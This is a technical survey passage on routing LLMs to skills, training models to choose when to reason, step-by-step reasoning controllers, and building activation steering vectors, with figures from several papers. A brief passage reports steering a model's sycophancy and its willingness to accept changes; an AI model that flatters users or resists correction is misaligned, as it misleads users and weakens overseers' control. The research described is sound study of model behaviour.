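In a live test with 177 tasks and 79 skills, Qwen3-32B loaded the right skill 1.1% of the time when it had to choose from a list, and 90.9% of the time with GAVEL. A small extra classifier decided when to look for a skill. Larger models choosing from a list in Codex loaded the right skill 65–86% of the time, but those figures come from another paper and a different agent program. A pair of ordinary search models reached 89.7% with Qwen3-32B, so nearly all of the improvement came from taking the choice out of the prompt, and very little from reading the model's activations. All of these percentages measure skill loading, and an agent can load the right skill and still fail the task.

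Another way to obtain a skill is to switch to a model that has it. *Skill-Based Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2026) routes among 16 whole models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model labels each practice question with the skills it needs, such as algebra or calculus. Every model gains a point in those skills for a correct answer and loses one for a wrong one. If a new question needs algebra, calculus and geometry, a model with scores of +3, +5 and −2 gets a total of 6. The system weights this total by the model's overall strength. It then selects three models, favouring those with high scores, and another model combines their answers.

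The system averaged 62.4% on four benchmarks, 8.15 points above the best rival that combined several models or copies of a model. Its lead was smaller, at 3.7 points, over a simpler method that samples the best single model five times and takes the most common answer. The researchers also tested the system on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, without making new skill profiles. With profiles from a broad set of college subjects, it scored 49.3% and its best rival scored 34.5%. With profiles from another maths competition, the system scored 52.0% and its best rival 48.8%. This comparison did not include the five-sample method. The skill labels seem to help on a new benchmark, but the system uses them to choose a model with the right strengths, which is easier than getting one model to use a particular ability.

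### Choosing whether to think

The routers described so far are separate from the model or read its activations. Developers can also train the model itself to choose, at least when the only options are to reason first or answer immediately. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025), an early attempt, first trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million examples, some with a reasoning trace and some without. Each kind of example had its own opening marker, so the marker a model wrote first determined whether it reasoned before answering.

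The models then learned when to use each mode through reinforcement learning. Each model wrote two responses per mode for every question. Training added a margin of 0.2 to the average score of the responses without reasoning, then rewarded the mode with the higher score. If responses with reasoning averaged 0.9 and those without averaged 0.8, the adjusted score for those without would be 1.0, so training would reward answering without reasoning. A larger margin therefore produces a model that reasons less often.

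To judge the choices, the researchers ran both modes on MATH500 and counted the one with the higher average score as correct, or the one with the shorter response when scores were nearly tied. The 7-billion-parameter model picked the correct mode 71.9% of the time, up from 34.2% before reinforcement learning. The smaller model reached only 54.4%, a weak result because always choosing the mode that is correct more often would score at least 50%.

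The reinforcement learning included no programming questions, yet the larger model began to reason more often on them, and its score on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, rose from 70.6% to 81.5%. This is some evidence of transfer, but the 1.7 million earlier training examples included code with reasoning traces, so the reinforcement learning may only have restored a tendency to reason about code that the model had already learned.

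Training on whole responses is expensive, and most of a response has nothing to do with the decision to reason. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, therefore train only the token that makes the decision. They call their method root-token policy optimisation. After the marker that opens the reasoning trace, a single line break leads into reasoning, and a double line break closes the trace at once and leads to the answer. The double line break is one token, and its probability serves as a measure of how strongly the model favours a short answer:

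$$p_{\text{short}}(x) = P(\text{double line break} \mid x, \text{opening marker})$$

Here x is the question. An operator can set a threshold and allow a short answer only when this probability exceeds it. After preliminary training on both modes, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters gave short answers to 62 of the 500 MATH500 problems at a threshold of 0.75. Its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% for the original model, which always reasoned. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised the number of short answers to 155 and reduced accuracy to 82.2%.

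The main training refines this probability. The model writes eight responses with reasoning and eight without, and each mode's reward depends on how many of its responses are correct, with a slight bonus for short ones. The update then changes the model only through the probability of that first token, and the rest of each response is used only to score the choice. Kim and colleagues estimate that this needs about 2% of the training compute of an earlier method, AdaptThink. However, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method's average accuracy on two maths benchmarks was 51.3%, compared with a reported 56.5% for AdaptThink.

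Qwen3-8B lost more accuracy. Its average on three maths benchmarks fell from 78.6% with reasoning always on to 62.0%, while it used 23% fewer tokens. The last column of the table gives the score expected if the same share of questions were picked at random for reasoning and each mode kept its original accuracy. This helps separate the effect of how much reasoning was used from how well the questions for it were chosen.

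| Benchmark | Always reasons | Never reasons | Questions reasoned on after training | Accuracy after training | Random choice, same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.6% | 84.1% | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 25.4% | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 20.8% | 53.1% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

The model reasoned more often on the two competition exams, which are much harder than MATH500. Within those exams, it chose when to reason no better than chance. Training may have weakened the reasoning mode itself, which would make the model's choices look worse than they were, but the user gets lower accuracy either way.

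All of this training used maths, but Kim and colleagues also tested the models on science and programming. The training carried over tolerably to science but badly to programming. Qwen3-8B scored 55.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 58.8% when it always reasoned. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, its score fell from 49.5% to 35.4%.

Commercial models make a similar choice automatically or offer it as a setting. Kim and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Claude as using black-box routing to avoid needless reasoning, so outsiders can't examine how the choice is made. Users can make part of the decision themselves by setting the effort level, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did when they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at "high" as a judge. This setting specifies how much the model should reason, but not whether it should plan, check or try another approach.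 It may not fully control the amount of reasoning either, since Lei and colleagues found visible reasoning with thinking off.

### Choosing again at every step

A single choice at the start can't make the model check its work after the first "8 km/h" and then stop, which requires a controller that keeps reading the trace. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* pairs an unchanged reasoning model with a 4-billion-parameter controller. At each paragraph break, the controller receives the steps so far and the percentage of the token budget that remains. It picks one of seven moves (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude) and writes the opening words of the next step. For a check, it might write "Wait, let me verify", and the reasoning model continues from there. This is a form of prefilling in which both the move and the wording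 depend on what has happened so far.

The controller first learned by imitation. The researchers took 7,500 traces from DeepSeek-R1, had another model label the move and opening phrase of every step, and trained the controller to predict them. Reinforcement learning then taught it to keep to a budget. If b is the fraction of the budget left at the end, and negative when the model overspends, the reward is

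$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\min(b, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.5\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer that runs 40% over budget earns 0.8. A wrong answer with 40% of the budget unused earns −0.2, which discourages the controller from stopping early on hard questions. In practice, the researchers ignored deviations of up to 10% from the budget.

With Qwen3-8B as the reasoning model, accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0.2–2.7 points and total tokens fell by 20–37%. The accuracy of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 but fell from 92.6% to 85.2% on MATH500. The researchers chose the budget for each result after trying a range of budgets on the same benchmark, so a user who has to guess the budget may get worse results. Counting the controller's own computation, total computation fell by about a quarter with the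 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but by only 1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Replacing parts of the controller shows that the choice of move matters. On AIME 2024, with a budget of about 10,000 tokens, the version trained only by imitation scored 56.7%. Forcing it to make random moves lowered accuracy to 41.3% and used more tokens. Accuracy was 49.3% with one stock phrase for each move, and 51.3% when the controller wrote phrases without naming a move. AIME has only 30 questions, each run five times, so the gap between 56.7% and 51.3% is about eight of 150 responses. These scores don't measure how often the reasoning model checked its work after an opening that called for a check.

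The controller was trained only on maths, and GPQA Diamond was again the test on unfamiliar material. The controller raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy there from 38.9% to 46.8% and the smallest model's from 18.2% to 30.1%. Random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so some of the smallest model's gain may come from giving usable answers more often. Without the controller, wrong attempts tended to be much longer than correct ones, and the researchers attribute the improvement to cutting off these long, confused traces. That would explain why a controller trained on maths can help with science, since deciding when to stop requires little knowledge of the subject.

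The controller also worked with reasoning models not used in its training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it saved 18–20% of tokens on three maths benchmarks, while accuracy changed by +0.6 to −2.5 points. The researchers did not test reasoning models with more than 8 billion parameters.

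## How a steering vector is built and applied

Steering a model with a vector means finding a direction in its activations that corresponds to the desired behaviour, then adding that direction to the activations while the model writes.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard recipe comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in their last letter. In one pair, both prompts ask whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, with option A for yes and option B for no. One prompt ends with "A" and the other with "B". For a vector that makes the model more willing to let people change it, the "A" prompt is the positive example and the "B" prompt is the negative one.

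The model reads both prompts, and the researchers record the activation of the answer letter at one layer. They repeat this for a whole set of pairs D and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[h_\ell(p,c^+) - h_\ell(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here p is the question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two letters, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer ℓ. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic of the question, largely cancels out. While the model generates its response, the software adds the vector at the chosen layer:

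$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation has three numbers, and that the activations average (2, 1, 0) over the positive examples and (0, 1, 1) over the negative ones. The difference is v = (2, 0, −1). The middle number is the same in both averages, so steering doesn't change it. If the current token's activation is h = (1, 1, 1) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is h + αv = (2, 1, 0.5), which is passed to the later layers.

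Building a vector this way took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, because the method only runs prompts through the model without training it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for accepting changes raised the average probability of the accepting answer on 50 new questions from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. The method always produces a vector, but that vector may not steer the model. The sycophancy vector had much less effect in the same model. Subtracting it lowered the sycophantic answer's probability from 63% to 56%, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 60%.

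### Layer, strength and steered tokens

The same pairs give a different vector at every layer. Panickssery and colleagues tested the vector from every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger model. Positive and negative examples begin to form separate groups about a third of the way through the network, sometimes suddenly. For refusal, the groups were visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

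A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when applied at other layers, even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. Activations also tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is relatively weaker at later layers, though that would explain a gradual decline better than a steep one.

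Panickssery and colleagues also had to limit the strength, because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at large multipliers. Another problem, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, is that a fixed α takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. In the toy example, a token already at the positive average, (2, 1, 0), gets the same push as any other and ends up well past that average, at (3, 1, −0.5).

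Researchers also differ on which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the user's prompt, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding the vector at every position. An earlier method used a single pair of prompts and steered only the first token, but it did not work consistently across behaviours. Steering every token limits how strongly each one can be steered before the text degrades, so Panickssery and colleagues suggested that steering fewer tokens might allow a stronger effect with the same loss of text quality.

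### Where the activations should come from

Building a steering vector starts with choosing which text the model reads and which token's activation to record. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only that choice. They steered three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters toward four kinds of target: mentioning something such as cats or coffee, adopting a style such as heavy use of emoji, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable.

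| Text the model reads | Activation of the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer yet | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

An emoji vector worked best when built from the last token before the answer, when the model had been told to use emoji but had not yet written any, and worst when built from text full of emoji. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering signals come from the point where a model is about to act, which they call the execution boundary. The reported percentages are the best scores over many combinations of layer and strength, so a user who must fix those settings in advance should expect lower scores. When the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, the last token before the answer still beat the average over finished answers.

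This isn't necessarily a problem for contrastive activation addition, even though that method takes activations at an answer letter the model has already been given. The model typically justifies its choice after the letter, so the behaviour is still under way. In Ye and colleagues' version, the last token comes at the end of a complete answer.

One experiment used 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, to separate showing a behaviour from being about to produce it. Once the model has answered "small" to "big", the task is finished. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that contained it. However, the texts without an answer also included an instruction, three worked examples or both, while the texts with an answer included neither. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a clearer statement of the task.

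The most useful practical result is a better choice of activation to subtract. A prompt that leads up to the word "dog" might end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the expected word "dog", but also the question, the chat format and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues ran the last question and the unfinished sentence again without the material about dogs, and subtracted the resulting activation. For vectors built by simple averaging, subtracting this activation instead of ordinary negative examples raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma-2-9B and from 35% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B. As with the paired prompts, a closer match between the two texts leaves less irrelevant material in the vector.

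### Probes, optimised vectors and sparse autoencoders

A difference of means is one way to turn activations into a direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around hundreds of concepts, compares several others.

A linear probe learns a weight vector w such that the dot product h · w is high for tokens from text with the concept and low for other tokens. This weight vector can then serve as the steering vector. Because the probe is trained to tell the two groups apart, w may rely on a feature that identifies the concept but does little to make the model express it.

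An optimised vector is trained for its effect on the output instead. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts w to make a set of desired responses y to prompts x as likely as possible while w is being added:

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{t} \log P\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + w\big)$$

Training a steering vector takes more computation than averaging, because every adjustment requires working backwards through the network. In a follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also trained the vector to make the desired response more likely than the model's original one, and to make the original more likely when the vector's direction is removed from the activations.

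Both papers give each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's request and fluency. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means vector scored 0.32, an optimised vector 0.79, and the version with the extra comparison 0.89. A written prompt scored higher than all three.

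The gap between 0.32 and 0.79 probably exaggerates the weakness of averaging. The optimised vectors benefited from a search over layers and training settings. The difference of means was computed from unmatched texts, with positive and negative examples that answered different requests, and it averaged over all the tokens of finished responses. Ye and colleagues' results indicate that this is a poor source for a steering vector. The difference-of-means vectors were still among the best at detecting concepts, which is further evidence that a direction can detect a concept well even if it is bad at steering the model towards it.

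Sparse autoencoders find directions without being told what to look for. The network expands an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets small values to zero. Each feature f has its own row $d_f$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activations. To steer, the software fixes the feature at a chosen value α and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels, leaving

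$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

This is also a steering vector, but the push shrinks when the feature is already active. That avoids the overshoot in the toy example, insofar as the feature measures the behaviour correctly.

It is hard to know what each feature stands for. On AxBench, features with automatically written labels scored only 0.19 in the Gemma setting above. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags from Stack Exchange posts. A feature was labelled "baseball", for example, if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They also tuned the strength for each feature separately. Their features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that trains small add-on weights, but scored below prompting. However, they kept only the best matches between features and tags, and a particular concept may have no feature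 that matches it well.

### Vectors that select a skill

Two papers from 2023 applied the same idea to tasks. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow" because the two examples show that the task is to name a colour. Inferring a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked whether the model condenses the examples into a single activation.

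The researchers gave the model examples of a task, followed by an unrelated word and an arrow ("Plum →"), and recorded the final arrow's activation at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of its accuracy with examples, while it reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor the vector. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When a model saw examples of picking the last item in a list, but the inserted vector came from examples of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

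Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 of them. To find the ones that carry the task, the researchers first averaged each head's output over prompts with good examples of task t. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear, and put one head's average output back in. The head's effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer y:

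$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\, a := \bar{a}^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

After averaging this effect over many tasks, they kept the ten strongest heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$, and added up their average outputs to get the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Adding the vector to the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers, raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. Adding a plain average of the activations instead raised it to only 9.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing skill the vector brings out.

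The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the French vector it writes "tous les jours".

Todd and colleagues then tested whether skills add up. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector makes the model copy the first item, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the first country's capital. If selecting an item and transforming it are separate parts of a vector, then

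$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

should produce "Paris". The table compares the sum with ten examples in the prompt and with a vector extracted from examples of the combined task.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
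| Put a verb in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum beat ten examples on three of the eight tasks tested. It failed at translation, but the model translated much better with examples, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failure.

### What one vector at one token can't carry

Most of these tasks are easy to infer and have one-token answers, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. Harder tests have shown limits in what a single vector can express and in how much of a task it covers.

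Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted task vector acts like a single worked example that blends the examples it was built from. In a simplified transformer, one example gives the model a rank-one mapping, whose outputs all lie along a single line. Such a mapping can't turn x into y and also y into x unless y is x or −x. They therefore predict that a task vector will fail on two-way tasks, such as switching each letter to the opposite case. With task vectors, Llama-7B scored 91% on lower to upper case and 99% on the reverse, but 55% when the task mixed both directions. With ordinary examples, it scored 100% on the mixed task. Inserting several vectors instead of one into a prompt that also contained examples improved scores on such tasks by only about two points.

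In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied when a usable vector exists. In Google's Gemma 3 models, once the prompt contained an example, a simple classifier could identify the task from the activation of almost any formatting token, but activations from most of those tokens had no effect when inserted elsewhere. Only the colon just before the answer reliably supplied a working vector, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding about the point of action. On two counting tasks, even that vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with 32 examples. When a task required a different operation on each word, the vector triggered only the first operation. A long task may therefore need a new vector at each stage.

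*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that overwriting one token's activation never transferred the task, even though probes identified the task perfectly. Overwriting several tokens about 30% of the way through the network transferred it 96% of the time. The paper attributes earlier single-token successes to averaging over prompts, which gathers information spread across many tokens. This explanation fits the results of Todd and colleagues, who averaged, better than those of Hendel and colleagues, who read each vector from one prompt. The single-token failure has not been fully reconciled with the earlier successes.

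### The linear assumption

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions, or as small sets of directions, in their activations. Steering needs more than that. Let F be everything the model computes after the steered layer. For a small push,

$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha\, J(h)\, v$$

where J(h) describes how sensitive the later layers are to each change in h. The same v goes into every token, but J(h) depends on the token and on the rest of the text. A vector has a consistent effect only if J(h)v stays similar from one input to the next, which it often doesn't. Doubling α doubles the effect only while the approximation holds, and strong pushes take the activation into regions where it may not.

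A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the encoding, not about how later layers respond to the direction.

Steering can also change one behaviour without affecting others only if their directions overlap little. Models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the usual explanation, superposition, in which the directions are densely packed and not fully at right angles. In the toy example, suppose a second concept has the direction u = (1, 1, 0). Before steering, h · u is 2. Adding half of v raises it to 3, so steering toward the first concept also strengthens the second.

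## Steering backtracking, checking and other reasoning behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues could build matched pairs of prompts because they supplied the answer letter themselves. Such pairs are harder to build for backtracking, which arises unprompted partway through a trace. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried taking a vector from an instruction instead. They measured how an instruction to reflect less changed a small distilled model's activations, then steered with the difference. Steering barely changed the average number of reflection keywords per response, which was 39.4 with the vector and 39.1 without it. Putting the same instruction in the prompt cut the average to 24.3. Researchers therefore usually build these vectors from the model's own traces, after finding the steps where the behaviour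 occurs.

### Vectors from labelled traces

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) steered three models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The later version of their paper, described here, used 500 tasks, up from 300 in an early version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 tasks in ten categories, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. GPT-4o split the models' traces into passages and gave each one of six labels: restating the task, deducing, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking.

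For each behaviour c, the vector $u_c$ is again a difference of means, here between the passages labelled with c and the whole dataset. The mean for the labelled passages also includes the token just before each one, to capture the point where the model switches to the behaviour. Ye and colleagues later found that such points give the best steering signals. Because the whole dataset only loosely matches the labelled passages, the vector may also reflect differences in topic or in position within the trace.

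To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much the model's next-token predictions would change if they added the vector just before the behaviour:

$$\Delta L \approx u_c^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_\ell}$$

Here L measures the change in the predictions, and the derivative is its sensitivity to the activation at layer ℓ. This takes much less compute than steering at every layer in turn. The effect peaked in the middle layers, such as layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model. A large value means that the predictions change, but not necessarily towards the intended behaviour, so the vectors still had to be tested on generated text.

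On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of the trace showing that behaviour, and subtracting the vector reduced it. A vector for adding knowledge also worked. When asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the steered 14-billion-parameter model began by listing facts about suits and combinations. The researchers did not steer deduction or restating the task, because ordinary models do these about as often as reasoning models.

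The study measured changes in behaviour, not whether the answers improved. It used GPT-4o's labels both to build the vectors and to score the steered text. The researchers acknowledge that some labels were wrong, and a consistent error, such as labelling doubt as backtracking, would affect both the vectors and the scores.

### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, built steering vectors from activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began. This is usually the start of the previous sentence, before a word such as "Wait" appears. In DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model, these vectors produced more backtracking than vectors taken from the backtracking itself.

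The researchers then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the reasoning model, and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding the base model's vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something that the reasoning model has learned to use as a cue for backtracking. Other vectors might still make a base model backtrack, since steering did produce reasoning behaviours in the hybrid of a base and a reasoning model described earlier.

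A vector could cause backtracking simply by raising the score of the word "Wait", which often leads to a change of approach. To test this, Ward and colleagues multiplied the vector v by $W_U$, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every token. They averaged the result over the set B of tokens containing "wait" or "but":

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} (W_U v)_t$$

A high s would mean that the vector favours these words directly, without help from the later layers. The base model's layer-10 vector did not have a notably positive s. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering. The layer-10 vector also failed to steer the base model, which suggests that it does not simply boost "Wait", since that would probably have worked there too. The later layers of the reasoning model must therefore turn the direction into backtracking.

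It is unclear what the direction represents. It was present in much of the unsteered text, often with no backtracking nearby, and some backtracking occurred without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several cues for backtracking. In their control tests, a vector for deduction and the model's average activation had much weaker effects, though random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more common.

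The study measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", but this measure becomes less reliable under steering. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword test as backtracking in unsteered text, compared with 48% at the two highest steering strengths. Some of the measured increase may therefore be extra "Waits" with no change of approach. When the researchers read flagged sentences themselves, they counted about 83% as genuine backtracking. The study covers one pair of models and did not measure the accuracy of their answers.

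### Choosing the steps to learn from

Keywords can also be used to choose the examples for building a vector. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split traces into steps at double line breaks and sorted the steps with a short list of rules. Steps that began with "Wait" or contained phrases such as "make sure" counted as reflection. Steps that began with "Alternatively" or mentioned "another approach" counted as transitions, where the model switches method. All other steps counted as execution. The vector is the average activation at the line breaks of execution steps minus the average for reflection and transition steps.

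Adding it at each line break makes the model more likely to continue its working. The aim was to reduce reflection and switching because, on problems of the same difficulty, incorrect responses contained many more of these steps than correct ones.

Steering reduced both behaviours and improved the answers. On MATH500, it cut the token use of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model by 30% and raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 78.0%. Much of that gain depends on the decoding method. The main tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and can trap a model in loops of rechecking. Chen and colleagues also tested random sampling, which makes such loops less likely.

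| Benchmark and model size | Greedy, unsteered | Greedy, steered | Sampled, unsteered | Sampled, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 1.5 billion | 67.0% | 78.0% | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| MATH500, 7 billion | 85.8% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 1.5 billion | 18.5% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 32.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, 7 billion | 44.5% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 56.3% |

On MATH500, sampling without steering scored higher than greedy decoding with steering. Steering still raised the sampled scores, by under 2 points on maths and by 2.6 and 6.6 points on programming. A user who samples would therefore see a much smaller gain than the 11 points that steering added to greedy decoding on MATH500.

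Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The model then used different wording for more of its reflection and switching, whereas steering reduced these reworded steps as well. Minimising both behaviours did not always give the best accuracy. On the harder MATH500 problems, the accuracy of the largest model, QwQ-32B-Preview, fell from 86.6% to 85.5% with greedy decoding. Reducing execution instead lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's overall MATH500 score from 85.8% to 65.0%.

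Zhuang and colleagues tested the quality of these keyword-based examples by taking 541 steps that the rules had marked as reflection or transition and letting the model continue ten times from just before each one. For 54% of the steps, the behaviour never reappeared. On average, it reappeared in about one in six continuations, and for only 36 steps did it reappear in at least eight of the ten.

The researchers take this as evidence that most keyword matches don't mark a genuine behaviour. That goes too far, because a step can be genuine reflection even if the model was unlikely to write it. But the finding does matter for building vectors. Suppose the activation at a step contains the behaviour's direction δ only when the model is already set on that behaviour, which happens with probability p. If the context and noise cancel on average, the difference between these steps and the execution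 steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx \bar{p}\,\delta$$

With all 541 steps, the average probability $\bar{p}$ is 0.167, so the vector has a sixth of the possible signal, and noise can easily obscure it. Keeping only the 36 stable steps raises $\bar{p}$ to about 0.9, although averaging over fewer steps also removes less noise.

With responses limited to 1,024 tokens, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on MATH500 with the original vector and 49.6% with the vector from the stable steps. Five random selections of the same number of steps averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from the choice of steps rather than their number. Zhuang and colleagues then removed directions associated with the question's subject, which added 0.8 points.

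With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model scored 60.8% unsteered, 73.4% with the SEAL vector and 78.4% with the final filtered vector. Both vectors left about the same number of reflection keywords per response (10.3 and 10.7), so cutting reflection further can't explain the extra five points. The filtered vector, being cleaner, may interfere less with the rest of the reasoning. The token limit also favours steering. This model averaged 4,526 tokens on the same benchmark in Chen and colleagues' greedy tests, so many unsteered responses must have run out of space before reaching an answer.

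### Starting from the model's own features

A vector averaged over labelled steps can mix several behaviours, because the same step may express doubt, check a result and suggest a new method. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for cleaner directions among the 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder. They first removed more than 99% of the features, keeping only those that strongly raised the scores of words typical of a reasoning strategy. They then steered with each remaining feature on a small set of responses and chose the one that most often produced the strategy.

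The table gives success rates on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Three language models voted on whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. "Averaged" vectors are built from labelled steps, using the method of Venhoff and colleagues.

| Strategy | Distilled Llama-8B, averaged | Distilled Llama-8B, feature | Qwen3-8B, averaged | Qwen3-8B, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
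| Understanding the problem | 69% | 88% | 74% | 92% |
| Planning | 82% | 86% | 85% | 92% |
| Backtracking | 67% | 69% | 55% | 78% |
| Verifying in another way | 48% | 76% | 51% | 70% |
| Exploring a hypothesis | 34% | 41% | 52% | 65% |

These success rates measure behaviour. To test accuracy, Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, appended "wait" to each trace and steered the continuation towards a strategy chosen by a trained router. On MATH500, this corrected 33% of the Llama model's errors and 24% of Qwen3-8B's, while "wait" alone corrected 21% and 18%. On AIME 2025, steering corrected only 6% and 14%. Steering improved on "wait" alone by an average of 7 percentage points, but only on answers already known to be wrong. Users usually can't identify these in advance, and the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers the same steering would make wrong.

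Fang and colleagues argue that their features do more than promote keywords. When they directly raised the score of "another", the model wrote "let me check m=another value" and went on testing numbers as before. On AIME, boosting keywords succeeded in 41% of cases, compared with 76% for the features. However, they steered at the last layer, where only a final rescaling and the conversion to token scores remain. A vector added there acts much like a fixed set of bonuses and penalties across the whole vocabulary. The features are therefore subtler than boosting a few keywords, but they still work by changing which words come next, unlike Ward and colleagues' layer-10 direction.

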